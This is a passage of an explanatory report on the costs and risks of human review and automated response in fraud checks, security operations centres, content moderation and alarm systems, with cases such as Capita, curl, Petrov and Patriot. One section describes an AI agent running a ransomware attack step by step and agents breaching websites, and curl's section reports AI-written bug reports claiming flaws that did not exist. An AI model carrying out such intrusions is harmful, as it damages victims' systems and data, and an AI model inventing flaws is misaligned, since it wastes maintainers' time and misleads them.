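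The drawback of waiting is that the results describe a past error rate. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that no number of past checks can guarantee today's error rate unless the company assumes a limit on how fast that rate can change. The company must then subtract the possible increase since the checks from the highest error rate it will accept. If it will accept 0.5% and the rate could have risen by 0.1 percentage points, the sample has to show a rate below 0.4%, which takes 748 checks. If the possible increase is as large as the acceptable rate, no sample is big enough.

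Deng also simulated random checks on past payment data, using a system that approved payments automatically only where the checks showed this was safe enough. On one set of online purchases, people had to review 27% of all payments when the system checked 5% at random, 23% at 10% and 38% at 30%. Analysts had to decide many payments when there were too few checks to show that automatic approval was safe enough, while too many checks took up the time that automation had saved. On two other datasets, where outcomes were known without delay, checking 20% required the least work, so a company would need to find its own rate.

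## What does human review cost?

The worked example in the last section used an invented figure of 20 for the cost of a review. In practice, most of the cost is wages. The work also harms reviewers if it is disturbing or relentless, and people lose privacy when reviewers see their private messages and photos.

### The wage bill

Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, imagines a mid-sized organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day and gives each one ten minutes of an analyst's time. Reviewing one day's alerts would take 750 hours, or nearly 94 eight-hour shifts with no breaks. The SANS Institute, a security training company, published the paper, and TandemTrace sponsored it. The paper uses TandemTrace's AI platform to illustrate its argument.

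The median annual wage for US information security analysts was $129,180 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over 2,080 paid hours a year, that is about $62 an hour, so a ten-minute review costs about $10. Reviewing all 4,500 daily alerts would cost about $47,000 a day, or $17 million a year. Covering every day, including weekends, would take about 132 full-time analysts, even if none took a holiday. Benefits, managers and software would add to the cost, although analysts who only do triage probably earn less than the median.

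Few organisations have nearly that many analysts. The *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that a fully staffed SOC most commonly has between 2 and 10 people, and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, which requires more than four full-time employees and costs about $544,000. A ten-person SOC that operates around the clock can therefore have only about two people on duty at once.

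The supercomputing centre described earlier had nine SOC staff and an average of about 87,000 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each alert would have required about 1,800 people. Fuchs's calculation shows why SOCs group alerts, filter them or leave them unread, but it is a poor guide to how many analysts to hire.

A proper investigation of an alert can take much longer than ten minutes. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports an average of 75 minutes, from a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. That is about $78 in wages. If the costs in the last section's example were in dollars, using $78 instead of $20 for a review would narrow the range in which review is the cheapest option from 0.5–31% to 1.1–27%.

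### Alerts that nobody investigates

Most published figures on uninvestigated alerts come from surveys that security companies paid for. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 649 IT and security practitioners in North America for Crogl, an AI security company, according to CIO Dive. Vectra AI, another security company, surveyed 1,450 people worldwide, according to TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026). Prophet Security surveyed 282 people in 2025, according to Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI*, and 250 in 2026.

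| Survey | Average alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | 4,330 | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 2,992 | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | Not given | 28% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | About 500 to 3,000, by company size | About 40% |

The wide spread is probably due largely to differences in what respondents count as an alert and as an investigation. In the Ponemon survey, an average of seven people handle the alerts, according to TechSpective's *your soc is investigating less than half its alerts every day* (2026). If they investigate 37% of 4,330 daily alerts, each person closes about 229 a day, or one about every two minutes in an eight-hour shift. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different companies, but many of these investigations must be quick looks or decisions about whole groups of alerts.

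An uninvestigated alert is often harmless. It may repeat another alert or record an attack that failed, as many did at the supercomputing centre. Still, 60% of respondents to Prophet Security's 2026 survey said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. This is a share of respondents, not of alerts, so the risk per alert could still be very low. But it suggests that many organisations fail to investigate some alerts that matter.

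### Banks and social media platforms

Banks have less freedom to leave alerts unread. Their software flags transactions that might be money laundering, and regulators expect staff to examine the alerts and record their reasons for closing them. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, surveyed 19 banks about 2017. Together they employed more than 14,000 people to prevent money laundering and comply with sanctions, and spent $2.4 billion on this work. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts.

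If each report came from one alert, 96% of the alerts were dismissed. The true share could be lower or higher, because one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with a tip from an employee. A report doesn't prove that a crime took place, and the number of reports doesn't show how useful they are to police. The spending comes to $150 per alert, but the review itself cost less because the spending also covered work such as checking customers' identities.

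Social media platforms use reviewers, known as content moderators, to judge posts that software or users have flagged. Facebook had about 15,000 in 2019, most of them working for contractors. The Verge, a technology news site, reported that year that moderators at one contractor in Arizona earned $28,800 a year, less than a quarter of the median security analyst's wage in 2025.

Some platforms are replacing moderators. In August 2025 TikTok put several hundred British jobs at risk, mostly in moderation, as it moved work to other European offices and contractors and relied more on AI. The company said automated systems already made more than 85% of its removals of rule-breaking posts. That figure does not measure mistaken removals or harmful posts the systems missed, so it cannot establish that the cuts were safe.

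### Harm to reviewers

Moderators may spend whole shifts looking at violence and sexual abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators and averaged about $4,600 each before legal fees, or roughly two months' wages at the Arizona contractor's rate.

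Expansión's *Lo que pides a la IA no es privado* (2026) cites a 2025 study of moderators in several countries, in which about 26% reached the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which is not a diagnosis. Without a comparison group, it is unclear from this figure how much of the illness the work caused. A psychiatrist who assessed 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya for a lawsuit reported in 2024 that 81% had severe or extremely severe PTSD. But people who join a lawsuit over their mental health are likely to be among the worst affected, so the 26% is a better, though still rough, guide to moderators in general.

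Analysts in a SOC seldom see such material. They more often complain about repetitive work and a lack of support. In the 2025 SANS survey, 62% of respondents said their organisation was not doing enough to keep good staff, and the most common length of service was three to five years. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations. Only 32% said management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 59% in a separate survey of 69 security executives.

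In the survey, 26% of the practitioners chose meaningful work as the best way to keep staff, 24% chose career progression, 16% training and 14% money. Reviewing a queue full of false alarms offers little meaningful work. Crowley expects high turnover where managers neglect these needs, but the survey does not measure how many analysts burn out or leave. The evidence of harm is therefore much stronger for moderators than for analysts.

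### Strangers reading private material

A reviewer who judges whether a conversation is dangerous has to read it. If the 10,098 alerts from the earlier base-rate example were private conversations, reviewers would read 9,999 harmless ones to find 99 real threats. Random checks add to the number of conversations read, and the 598 dismissed cases in the last section's example would be ones the detector had already classified as harmless.

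Some of this material is very personal. Business Today reports that Anthropic's safety systems flagged a diary entry that a woman in Florida had shared with its chatbot, Claude. A human reviewer read the entry, judged it a credible threat and reported it to the police.

AI companies also have people read users' material for reasons unrelated to threats. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) drew on internal documents about contractors who rate image edits by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. At least hundreds of contractors see users' requests and uploaded photos. They compare two edits of each photo and choose the one that better follows the request, even when the request is to shorten a real woman's skirt. One worker said that faces were always visible and that many requests were sexual and "dubiously consensual".

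Photos uploaded to Copilot can reach human reviewers, reportedly with faces unblurred, and the people pictured may never have used Copilot (Digital Trends, *Copilot photo uploads can reach human reviewers, and faces reportedly aren’t blurred*). The article notes that Cox's investigation for 404 Media did not establish how often uploads reach a reviewer. Microsoft's response to 404 Media was that, in line with its terms of use, it draws on customer data both to make its products better and to enforce its code of conduct.

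Microsoft's privacy FAQ for an older version of Copilot says people may review some conversations, and that users cannot opt out when the company suspects a violation of its code. Mynavi News' *Copilotのプロンプトや画像、人間の委託作業員がレビュー* (2026) adds that the FAQ does not apply to the version released in August 2026. It is unclear whether the FAQ refers to the same work as the image ratings.

The two kinds of review should have different rules. A company can test image edits on photos from people who have agreed to it, so it has little excuse for showing contractors a stranger's face. In threat review, it cannot ask a possible attacker for consent in the same way, but it can hide names until a reviewer needs them, show the flagged passage first, and record who opened which conversation. But hiding too much would cause mistakes, because a reviewer may need the rest of the conversation to recognise a joke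 or a piece of fiction.

### How cheap reports overwhelmed curl

Some organisations also review reports from outsiders, which AI has made much easier to write. A well-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, writes in *The pressure* that there are perhaps thirty billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and much else. His small team checks every report of a possible security flaw.

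From April 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who find security flaws. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each. For several years more than 15% of reports were correct, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Many of the reports were what Stenberg calls "AI slop". They described flaws that did not exist, and disproving them could take a long time.

The reward made even a poor report worth sending. A report with a 2% chance of being right had an expected payment of about $23, which could justify a few minutes with a chatbot but not days of research. The curl team had to check each report, however little effort had gone into it. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the problem, although other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, saw no similar rise in reports.

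Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed them in public, which helped only somewhat. He decided against charging for each report because international payments would create more work and a fee could put off people who had found real flaws. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

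The poor reports then largely stopped, but the work increased. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported that the share of correct reports had returned to about 15% or 16%, while the number of reports had doubled. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use. The end of the bounty may have driven away careless reporters, but AI tools were also getting better at finding flaws, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

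If the project received 100 reports in 2025 and 200 over the same period in 2026, the shares Stenberg gives would mean that real flaws rose from at most 5 to about 30, and other reports from at least 95 to about 170. The team would have more of both to handle, even though precision had tripled. Real flaws also take more work after review, because someone has to write a fix, find out which versions are affected and publish a warning. By the time Stenberg wrote *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one report a day and he was spending almost all his time on them. His wife was worried about his working hours for the first time.

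In July 2026, the curl project accepted security reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, told everyone else to wait until August to report their findings. A break like this is reasonable for an exhausted team, but it leaves users exposed for longer if someone finds a serious flaw. In September, an Anthropic researcher reported such a flaw, which could, under rare conditions, let an attacker run code on a user's computer.

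Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains how anyone can comment on a report or dispute the team's verdict. This lets attackers read about a flaw before users have a fixed version. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws because he sees no other way to keep up.

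In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, after a curl maintainer had signed up for it. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but it greatly overstated how many were security flaws. The team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw. Better AI has made curl safer, with 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far in 2026, but the people who run these tools still leave much of the checking and repair to the project. Companies that depend on curl could pay for more of that work, as Stenberg has asked them to.

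### What cheaper triage saves

AI can also do much of the checking. Suppose 1% of Fuchs's 4,500 daily alerts are real and the organisation uses the three-agent system that Tsegai and colleagues tested. At the error rates from that test, the system would pass on about 44 real alerts and 52 false ones.

| Who reviews what | Hours a day | Wages a year |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts review all 4,500 alerts, 10 minutes each | 750 | $17.0 million |
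| Analysts review 96 alerts, 10 minutes each | 16 | $0.4 million |
| Analysts review 96 alerts, 75 minutes each | 120 | $2.7 million |

The last row is more realistic, because the remaining alerts would need a proper investigation. The wage bill still falls by 84%, not counting the cost of the software. The system would also dismiss about 1.4 real alerts a day. Some would belong to attacks that raised other alerts, but the organisation would still need to check a sample of the dismissed cases. At 75 minutes each, the 598 checks from the last section would cost about $46,000, almost as much as spending ten minutes on every alert for one day.

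This saving is relative to a team that hardly any organisation has. A SOC with seven analysts that now leaves most alerts unread would probably keep its analysts and cover more alerts, so it would gain protection but save little money. If a person must approve urgent actions, the SOC would still need someone on duty at night, because an attack can spread while the system waits for approval.

Fuchs cites research in which teams of people and AI did about 25% better than either alone. The much larger reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues found that such teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, so organisations should not count on that gain. Savings also depend on fitting AI into daily work. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% said the tools were a defined part of their SOC's operations. Half the respondents to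 the Ponemon survey named difficulty fitting AI into existing work as one of the biggest barriers.

AI triage can also reduce the loss of privacy. If a system with the same error rates screened the 10,098 flagged conversations, people would read about 117 harmless ones instead of 9,999. The company would still scan everyone's messages, and sending them to an outside supplier creates a new risk. In the Ponemon survey, 61% of respondents were highly concerned that AI suppliers would use their security data to train or improve the suppliers' own services.

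If AI removes the obvious cases, fewer moderators need to see the worst images. But if it mainly clears harmless posts, the remaining moderators will see disturbing material for more of each shift. A platform could use some of the money it saves to shorten those shifts and warn moderators about disturbing content before they see it. One of the Copilot contractors asked for such a warning after opening a task that contained upskirt photos.

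## Who may act on a cyberattack, and how fast?

Because delay and error can both do harm, each SOC has to decide which actions its software may take alone and who must be available to approve the rest.

### Who does what in a SOC

Analysts in a large SOC follow set procedures. Software gives each new alert a priority, typically from P1 for critical down to P5 for minor, and the SOC sets a target response time for each level. An alert may also come with a runbook, which lists what to check and how to contain the attack.

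SOCs have automated some of these procedures for years. A firewall blocks traffic that matches a rule. A playbook, which is a runbook turned into a script, runs its steps in the same order every time, such as blocking a web address, deleting an email and opening a ticket. An AI agent instead chooses its next step based on what it has found so far. ITBusinessNet's *Why “Agentic AI” in the SOC Still Needs Human Oversight* (2026) compares this to the work of a junior analyst.

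Crowley's 2026 survey lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions that SOCs most often outsource. Some providers cover only nights and weekends, while others do all the initial triage and pass serious cases to the customer's staff. The contract needs to specify whether the provider may isolate one of the customer's computers or must phone someone who can.

Large providers already leave most of the sorting to machines. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a service whose software picks out 14 million possible signs of attack a day and which sends customers about 36,000 warnings a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 signs.

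By late 2026 AI agents were doing much of the first-line investigation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a survey by Strike48, a security start-up, of 534 security and IT leaders. Of these, 74% had agents in their security operations centre, up from 36% in May. To adapt, 42% were retraining first-tier analysts to supervise agents and 38% were moving them into investigation. In a separate survey, 24% of analysts said AI had limited their chances to build skills, the loss Bainbridge warned of in 1983.

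### How many agents act without approval?

Surveys differ on how many SOCs let AI agents act on alerts as well as investigate them. In Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, 14% of security professionals let AI take some corrective actions independently, 70% required a person's approval and 13% allowed only recommendations. In the Strike48 survey, 30% gave agents high or full autonomy, another 23% let them act within defined boundaries, and 47% had people carry out or approve the actions.

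Different wording may explain much of the gap. Darktrace asked about corrective actions, while "autonomy" in the Strike48 survey could include an agent that only investigates and closes alerts. Both companies sell AI security tools. Crowley's survey is the closest to independent, but it covers whether AI has a defined place in the SOC's work, not what the AI may do there. Most SOCs probably still want a person involved before AI disrupts anything, but the share is uncertain.

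### The attacker's clock

Security companies often measure an attacker's speed by breakout time, the time between getting into one computer and moving to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from about 48 the year before, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Some attackers steal data without moving to a second computer. One group that tricks employees over the phone went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, according to CrowdStrike's threat hunters.

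*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Where one criminal group got in and handed over to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the 22 seconds does not measure the time to any damage. Such hand-offs also appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Across all investigations, the median time that attackers were inside before anyone detected them rose from 11 days to 14, and for spies it was 122 days. Faster approval would not have shortened that time, because nobody had yet noticed the attackers.

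AI agents can now run much of an attack themselves. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig documented an extortion attack that it named JADEPUFFER (Business Standard, *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*). The agent entered through a server with a known, unpatched flaw and found passwords there and on a storage system that still had its factory login. It used them to reach a company database, where it created an administrator account. Its first login with that account failed, but within 31 seconds it had diagnosed the fault, rewritten its code and got in. It tested for about eight minutes whether it could take over the underlying server, then scrambled more than 1,300 records, left a ransom note and wiped whole databases. An analyst who noticed the new account would have had about eight minutes to disable it before the agent began scrambling records.

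Some AI-run attacks are slower. In a campaign that began in September 2026, agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and spent an average of about 23 hours on each one they breached, according to Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions*. The researcher who found the campaign estimated that each successful breach cost $50. At that price, attacks will probably become more numerous as well as faster.

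### The reviewer's clock

The ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* compares the response times that 16 SOC providers promised for high-priority alerts. These times ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged 68 minutes. Actual times may differ, and a response may be only the start of an investigation. Prophet Security's survey found that investigations took 75 minutes on average. At either speed, the average criminal attack would spread before the SOC contained it.

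AI shortens the investigation but not the wait for a person to approve the response. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), which gives a vendor's view, describes a company that cut its average investigation time by 95%. A cut of that size would reduce a 75-minute investigation to about four minutes. If an on-call manager then takes ten minutes to answer the phone, approval becomes the longest part of the response. The total of about 14 minutes is still only half the average breakout time, so approval can be fast enough for many attacks if someone is ready to give it, but not for an attack that spreads in 27 seconds.

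### Fifty-eight hours at Capita

Capita is a British outsourcing company that runs pension schemes and other services. On the morning of 22 March 2023, an employee's laptop downloaded a malicious file, and within ten minutes a detector raised a P2 alert, the second-highest priority. The ICO's notice gives the times of the events that followed.

| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 minutes | A second alert warns of a missed response target |
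| 4 hours 21 minutes | The attacker logs in as an administrator of the network |
| 29 hours | A detector sees malware collecting passwords on the laptop |
| 58 hours | The SOC isolates the laptop |
| 7 days | The attacker starts copying data out |
| Nearly 9 days | The attacker deploys ransomware |

The attacker stole about 6.7 million people's records from Capita. The ICO concluded that isolating the laptop within one hour, or even four, would probably have prevented the theft. Capita admitted liability and agreed to pay £14 million, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

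Capita said its software had stopped the malicious file straight away, but by then the file had installed two other attack programs. Capita's SOC needed a person to isolate a laptop, and it often had only one analyst per shift. In every month since November 2022, the SOC had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of P2 alerts.

The delay came from waiting for someone to look at the alert, not for a manager to approve a response. More analysts might have been enough, because this attacker took more than four hours to gain control of the network, but automatic isolation would have worked even if no analyst was free. Better protection of administrator accounts would also have helped, and Capita's own security tests had exposed that weakness by August 2022.

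### When Microsoft locked out its customers' staff

Automatic protection can also do harm, as it did in April 2025 to users of Entra ID, the Microsoft service that handles logins for many organisations. Microsoft had mistakenly kept internal logs of some users' login tokens, the temporary codes that keep a person signed in. According to Microsoft's explanation, reported by the security company SOCRadar, cancelling those tokens set off false alerts about leaked passwords, which locked out a small percentage of users.

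Administrators in many organisations found accounts blocked at the same time, and many suspected a false alarm because the passwords were unique, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator who was also locked out describes tracing the cause to an unfamiliar Microsoft component. The log entries appear to date from Saturday 19 April, a day before the five-hour window in which Microsoft said the fault occurred.

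An analyst's mistake usually affects one account, but a faulty automatic rule can affect thousands before anyone looks. An hourly limit on how many accounts the system may lock would reduce this danger without requiring a person to approve each lock. A real attack with thousands of stolen passwords would also reach the limit, so the system should then call in a person, not just stop locking accounts.

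### Matching authority to the action

In *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (IT-Online, 2026), Sasha Slankamenac, an AI specialist at the technology company Dariel, proposes giving software less authority as an action becomes harder to reverse or affects more of the organisation. The table applies this principle to five actions.

| Action | Reversibility | Damage if wrong | Suitable authority |
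|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an address in a threat database | Nothing to reverse | Almost none | Automatic |
| Quarantine an email | Reversible in seconds | A late message, occasionally an urgent one | Automatic, with random checks |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Usually reversible in minutes | One person cannot work until someone checks | Automatic on strong evidence, up to a set number an hour |
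| Disable an administrator | Quick, if another administrator can log in | Maintenance stops and responders may lose access | Approval by someone on call, or a brief automatic suspension during an attack |
| Shut down a plant | Slow, and a restart may take days | Lost production and possible danger to people | Plant managers and engineers, with software only advising |

Disabling an administrator account is the hardest case because delay and error can both do serious damage. At Capita, an administrator account let the attacker move freely through the network. But disabling such an account may lock out the person trying to stop the attack, so a company should keep an emergency account that the automatic system cannot lock.

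A SOC may also know too little about a plant to judge whether stopping it is safe. In Crowley's survey, only 16% of respondents said their SOC covered all their at-risk industrial and other connected equipment. Crowley notes that recovery of such equipment can take days or weeks. Safety equipment that stops a machine when it detects physical danger must still work without waiting for a SOC.

### Approval in advance, time limits and rollback

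Approval in advance means that managers agree to a type of action before any attack. A rule might let the system isolate an employee's laptop if two separate detectors find attack software on it, but never more than ten laptops in an hour. Slankamenac suggests that leaders identify the processes that can tolerate immediate action, and accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of the actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand.

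If 1% of alerts were real, more than half of the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues' three-agent system passed on would be false, so its output alone would not justify isolating a laptop automatically.

Vendors therefore recommend starting with an agent that only proposes actions. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos says the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an AI's decisions. The number of decisions reviewed matters more than the number of days. If a team checks one proposed isolation a day and finds no mistakes in 90 days, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3.3%. After 180 days without a mistake, the limit falls to 1.7%.

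The agent's permissions should enforce the rule, because an agent may misread a written instruction. In the Strike48 survey, 46% of leaders listed such technical limits among their requirements for trusting an agent. Cisco Talos recommends giving an agent no more access than the most junior threat hunter has.

With a time limit, the system acts at once but only for a set period. It might isolate a laptop for 30 minutes and page an analyst, who can release the laptop early or extend the isolation. The company has to choose what happens if nobody answers. At Capita, a 30-minute isolation that expired would have reconnected the laptop almost four hours before the attacker became an administrator. Keeping an ordinary laptop isolated and paging a second person would be safer, but expiry may be better for a machine that people's safety depends on.

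Rollback means returning a system to its earlier state after a mistake. It requires a record of what the agent changed, and someone who can still log in to change it back. In the Strike48 survey, 40% of leaders wanted a reliable way to undo any action. But undoing an action can also be a mistake. Capita reconnected the original laptop on 28 March after a virus scan found nothing, but the attacker already controlled an administrator account and began stealing data the next day.

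### Is approval a bottleneck or a safeguard?

The 22-second hand-off is too narrow a figure to support Google Cloud's (2026) claim that triage at human speed is obsolete. A better argument for isolating machines without approval is that wrongly isolating a laptop interrupts one employee's work for an hour or so, while failing to isolate a compromised one can lose a company its whole network. Those who favour approval can rightly reply that a well-staffed SOC would have caught the Capita attack in time, but many SOCs have nobody free to respond, especially at night.

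ITBusinessNet argues that an analyst should approve every account suspension, isolation and automated repair. It says a wrong assumption early in an investigation affects every later step, so the agent becomes more confident as its errors grow. In *AI in the SOC*, Rowe reports a similar view from Dan Petrillo of the security company BlueVoyant, who adds that SOC data is noisy and scattered across tools. An attacker could also plant false evidence to make an automated system lock out the company's own defenders.

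Approval removes only some of these dangers. In Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, analysts who saw its verdicts agreed with 54% of its wrong "malicious" verdicts and 88% of its correct ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 isolations, 980 right and 20 wrong. Approvers with the same error rates would stop about 9 of the wrong ones but also block about 118 of the right ones. Even ignoring the delay, their approval would be worthwhile only if a wrong action did about 13 times as much harm as failing to take a right one.

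The trial used emails and planted errors, so 13 is only a rough guide. It still suggests that requiring approval to isolate an ordinary laptop does more harm than good once the agent is this accurate. But shutting down a plant could easily cost more than 13 times as much as the attack it was meant to stop, and an engineer there can check facts that the agent doesn't have.

Disabling an administrator's account falls somewhere in between, and the right rule may depend on the hour. During the day, a colleague can confirm in two minutes whether the administrator is the one logged in. If nobody is on call at three in the morning, a rule that requires approval gives the attacker until the start of the working day. In that case, the company should either pay someone to be on call overnight or let the system suspend the account until morning.

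## What happens when an automated alarm can lead to force?

When an alert can lead to a missile launch or an armed police response, a mistake can be impossible to reverse. Several people usually handle the alert before force is used, and any of them might stop the response. Whether they do depends largely on what they know about the evidence behind the alert.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system reported to a Soviet command centre south of Moscow that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Four more warnings followed within minutes. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

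Petrov expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since an attack with five would provoke retaliation without preventing it. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only the year before. Ground radars showed no missiles, but they could not have detected real ones for several more minutes. Petrov, the source for most of these details, said years later that he had been far from certain.

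*False Alarm, Nuclear Danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like rocket flames. All five warnings had the same cause, so the last four did not confirm the first.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed this in 2006, saying that Soviet leaders would never have launched on a single system's warning. His superiors might well have stopped the response, but they would have had only minutes to decide, and a warning confirmed by the duty officer would have been harder to doubt.

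### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at hostile ones. Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The missile seemed to be coming straight at them. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado jet that was descending to its base after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen.

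The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the Patriot system wrongly gave the Tornado the symbol for an anti-radiation missile. Its computer classified targets by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered a coded radio signal called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered models from all over the world and not only the known threat from Iraq. The lack of an IFF answer helped produce the symbol, and then seemed to support it when an IFF query went unanswered.

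The crew had little else to go on. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. Nobody had loaded one of the IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew followed their rules of engagement, and the decision to fire was formally theirs, but they had neither the information nor the time to overrule the system.

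On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion, nine of them Iraqi missiles and two of them friendly aircraft. Their precision was therefore 82%, which is higher than most SOCs achieve. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With so many friendly aircraft in view, Patriot was likely to misidentify at least one even if its error rate was very low.

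Opinions differ on who or what was at fault. The general in charge of the Army's air defence branch complained of crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley, in *Patriot Wars*, blames a mix of human and machine failures, and *Machine Failing* (2024) treats the shootings as a case of flawed software development. The Tornado inquiry only partly supports the general's complaint, because the Army had trained its crews to trust the automation.

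The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. That would help only if operators could also check the symbol on their screen against other information. Petrov knew what a real attack should look like and could consult a second warning system, while the Patriot crew had only one screen and a weak radio link.

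### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland uses a detector called Omnilert to look for guns in its security camera images. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was holding a bag of Doritos while he and three friends waited for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School. Most of the times below come from the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from the four students' lawsuit, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026).

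| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

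At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, made the four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the lawsuit.

Omnilert's staff review images of possible guns before the company forwards them, and the first reviewer accepted this one. A spokesperson told CBS News for *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the object closely resembled a gun. The next three reviewers saw that it was not a gun and cancelled the alert within two minutes, which would have ended the response if it had depended only on them.

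But the alert had also gone to people with no part in the decision. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people received it, five from the school system and ten from the police, The Baltimore Banner reports. One of them was the school's principal. Principals get alerts only for awareness, and the central safety office decides whether to call the police. The principal opened the link on her phone, paused the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general noted that anyone doing this could easily miss the text message announcing a cancellation. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

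The principal's uncertainty also seems not to have reached the first officer. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, she wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. The district says the officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

One of the police department's own sergeants had already helped to cancel the alert, but nothing in the official timeline indicates that anyone at the precinct knew this. According to Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, a lawyer for the students says the officers had a picture of the boy holding the bag. If so, they could have questioned the report of a gun themselves.

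The superintendent defended the system by saying that a person has to verify a threat before the police respond. Under the official procedure, the safety office does call the police only after validating an alert, but cancelling the alert in Omnilert could not stop a principal and a police officer from making phone calls. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

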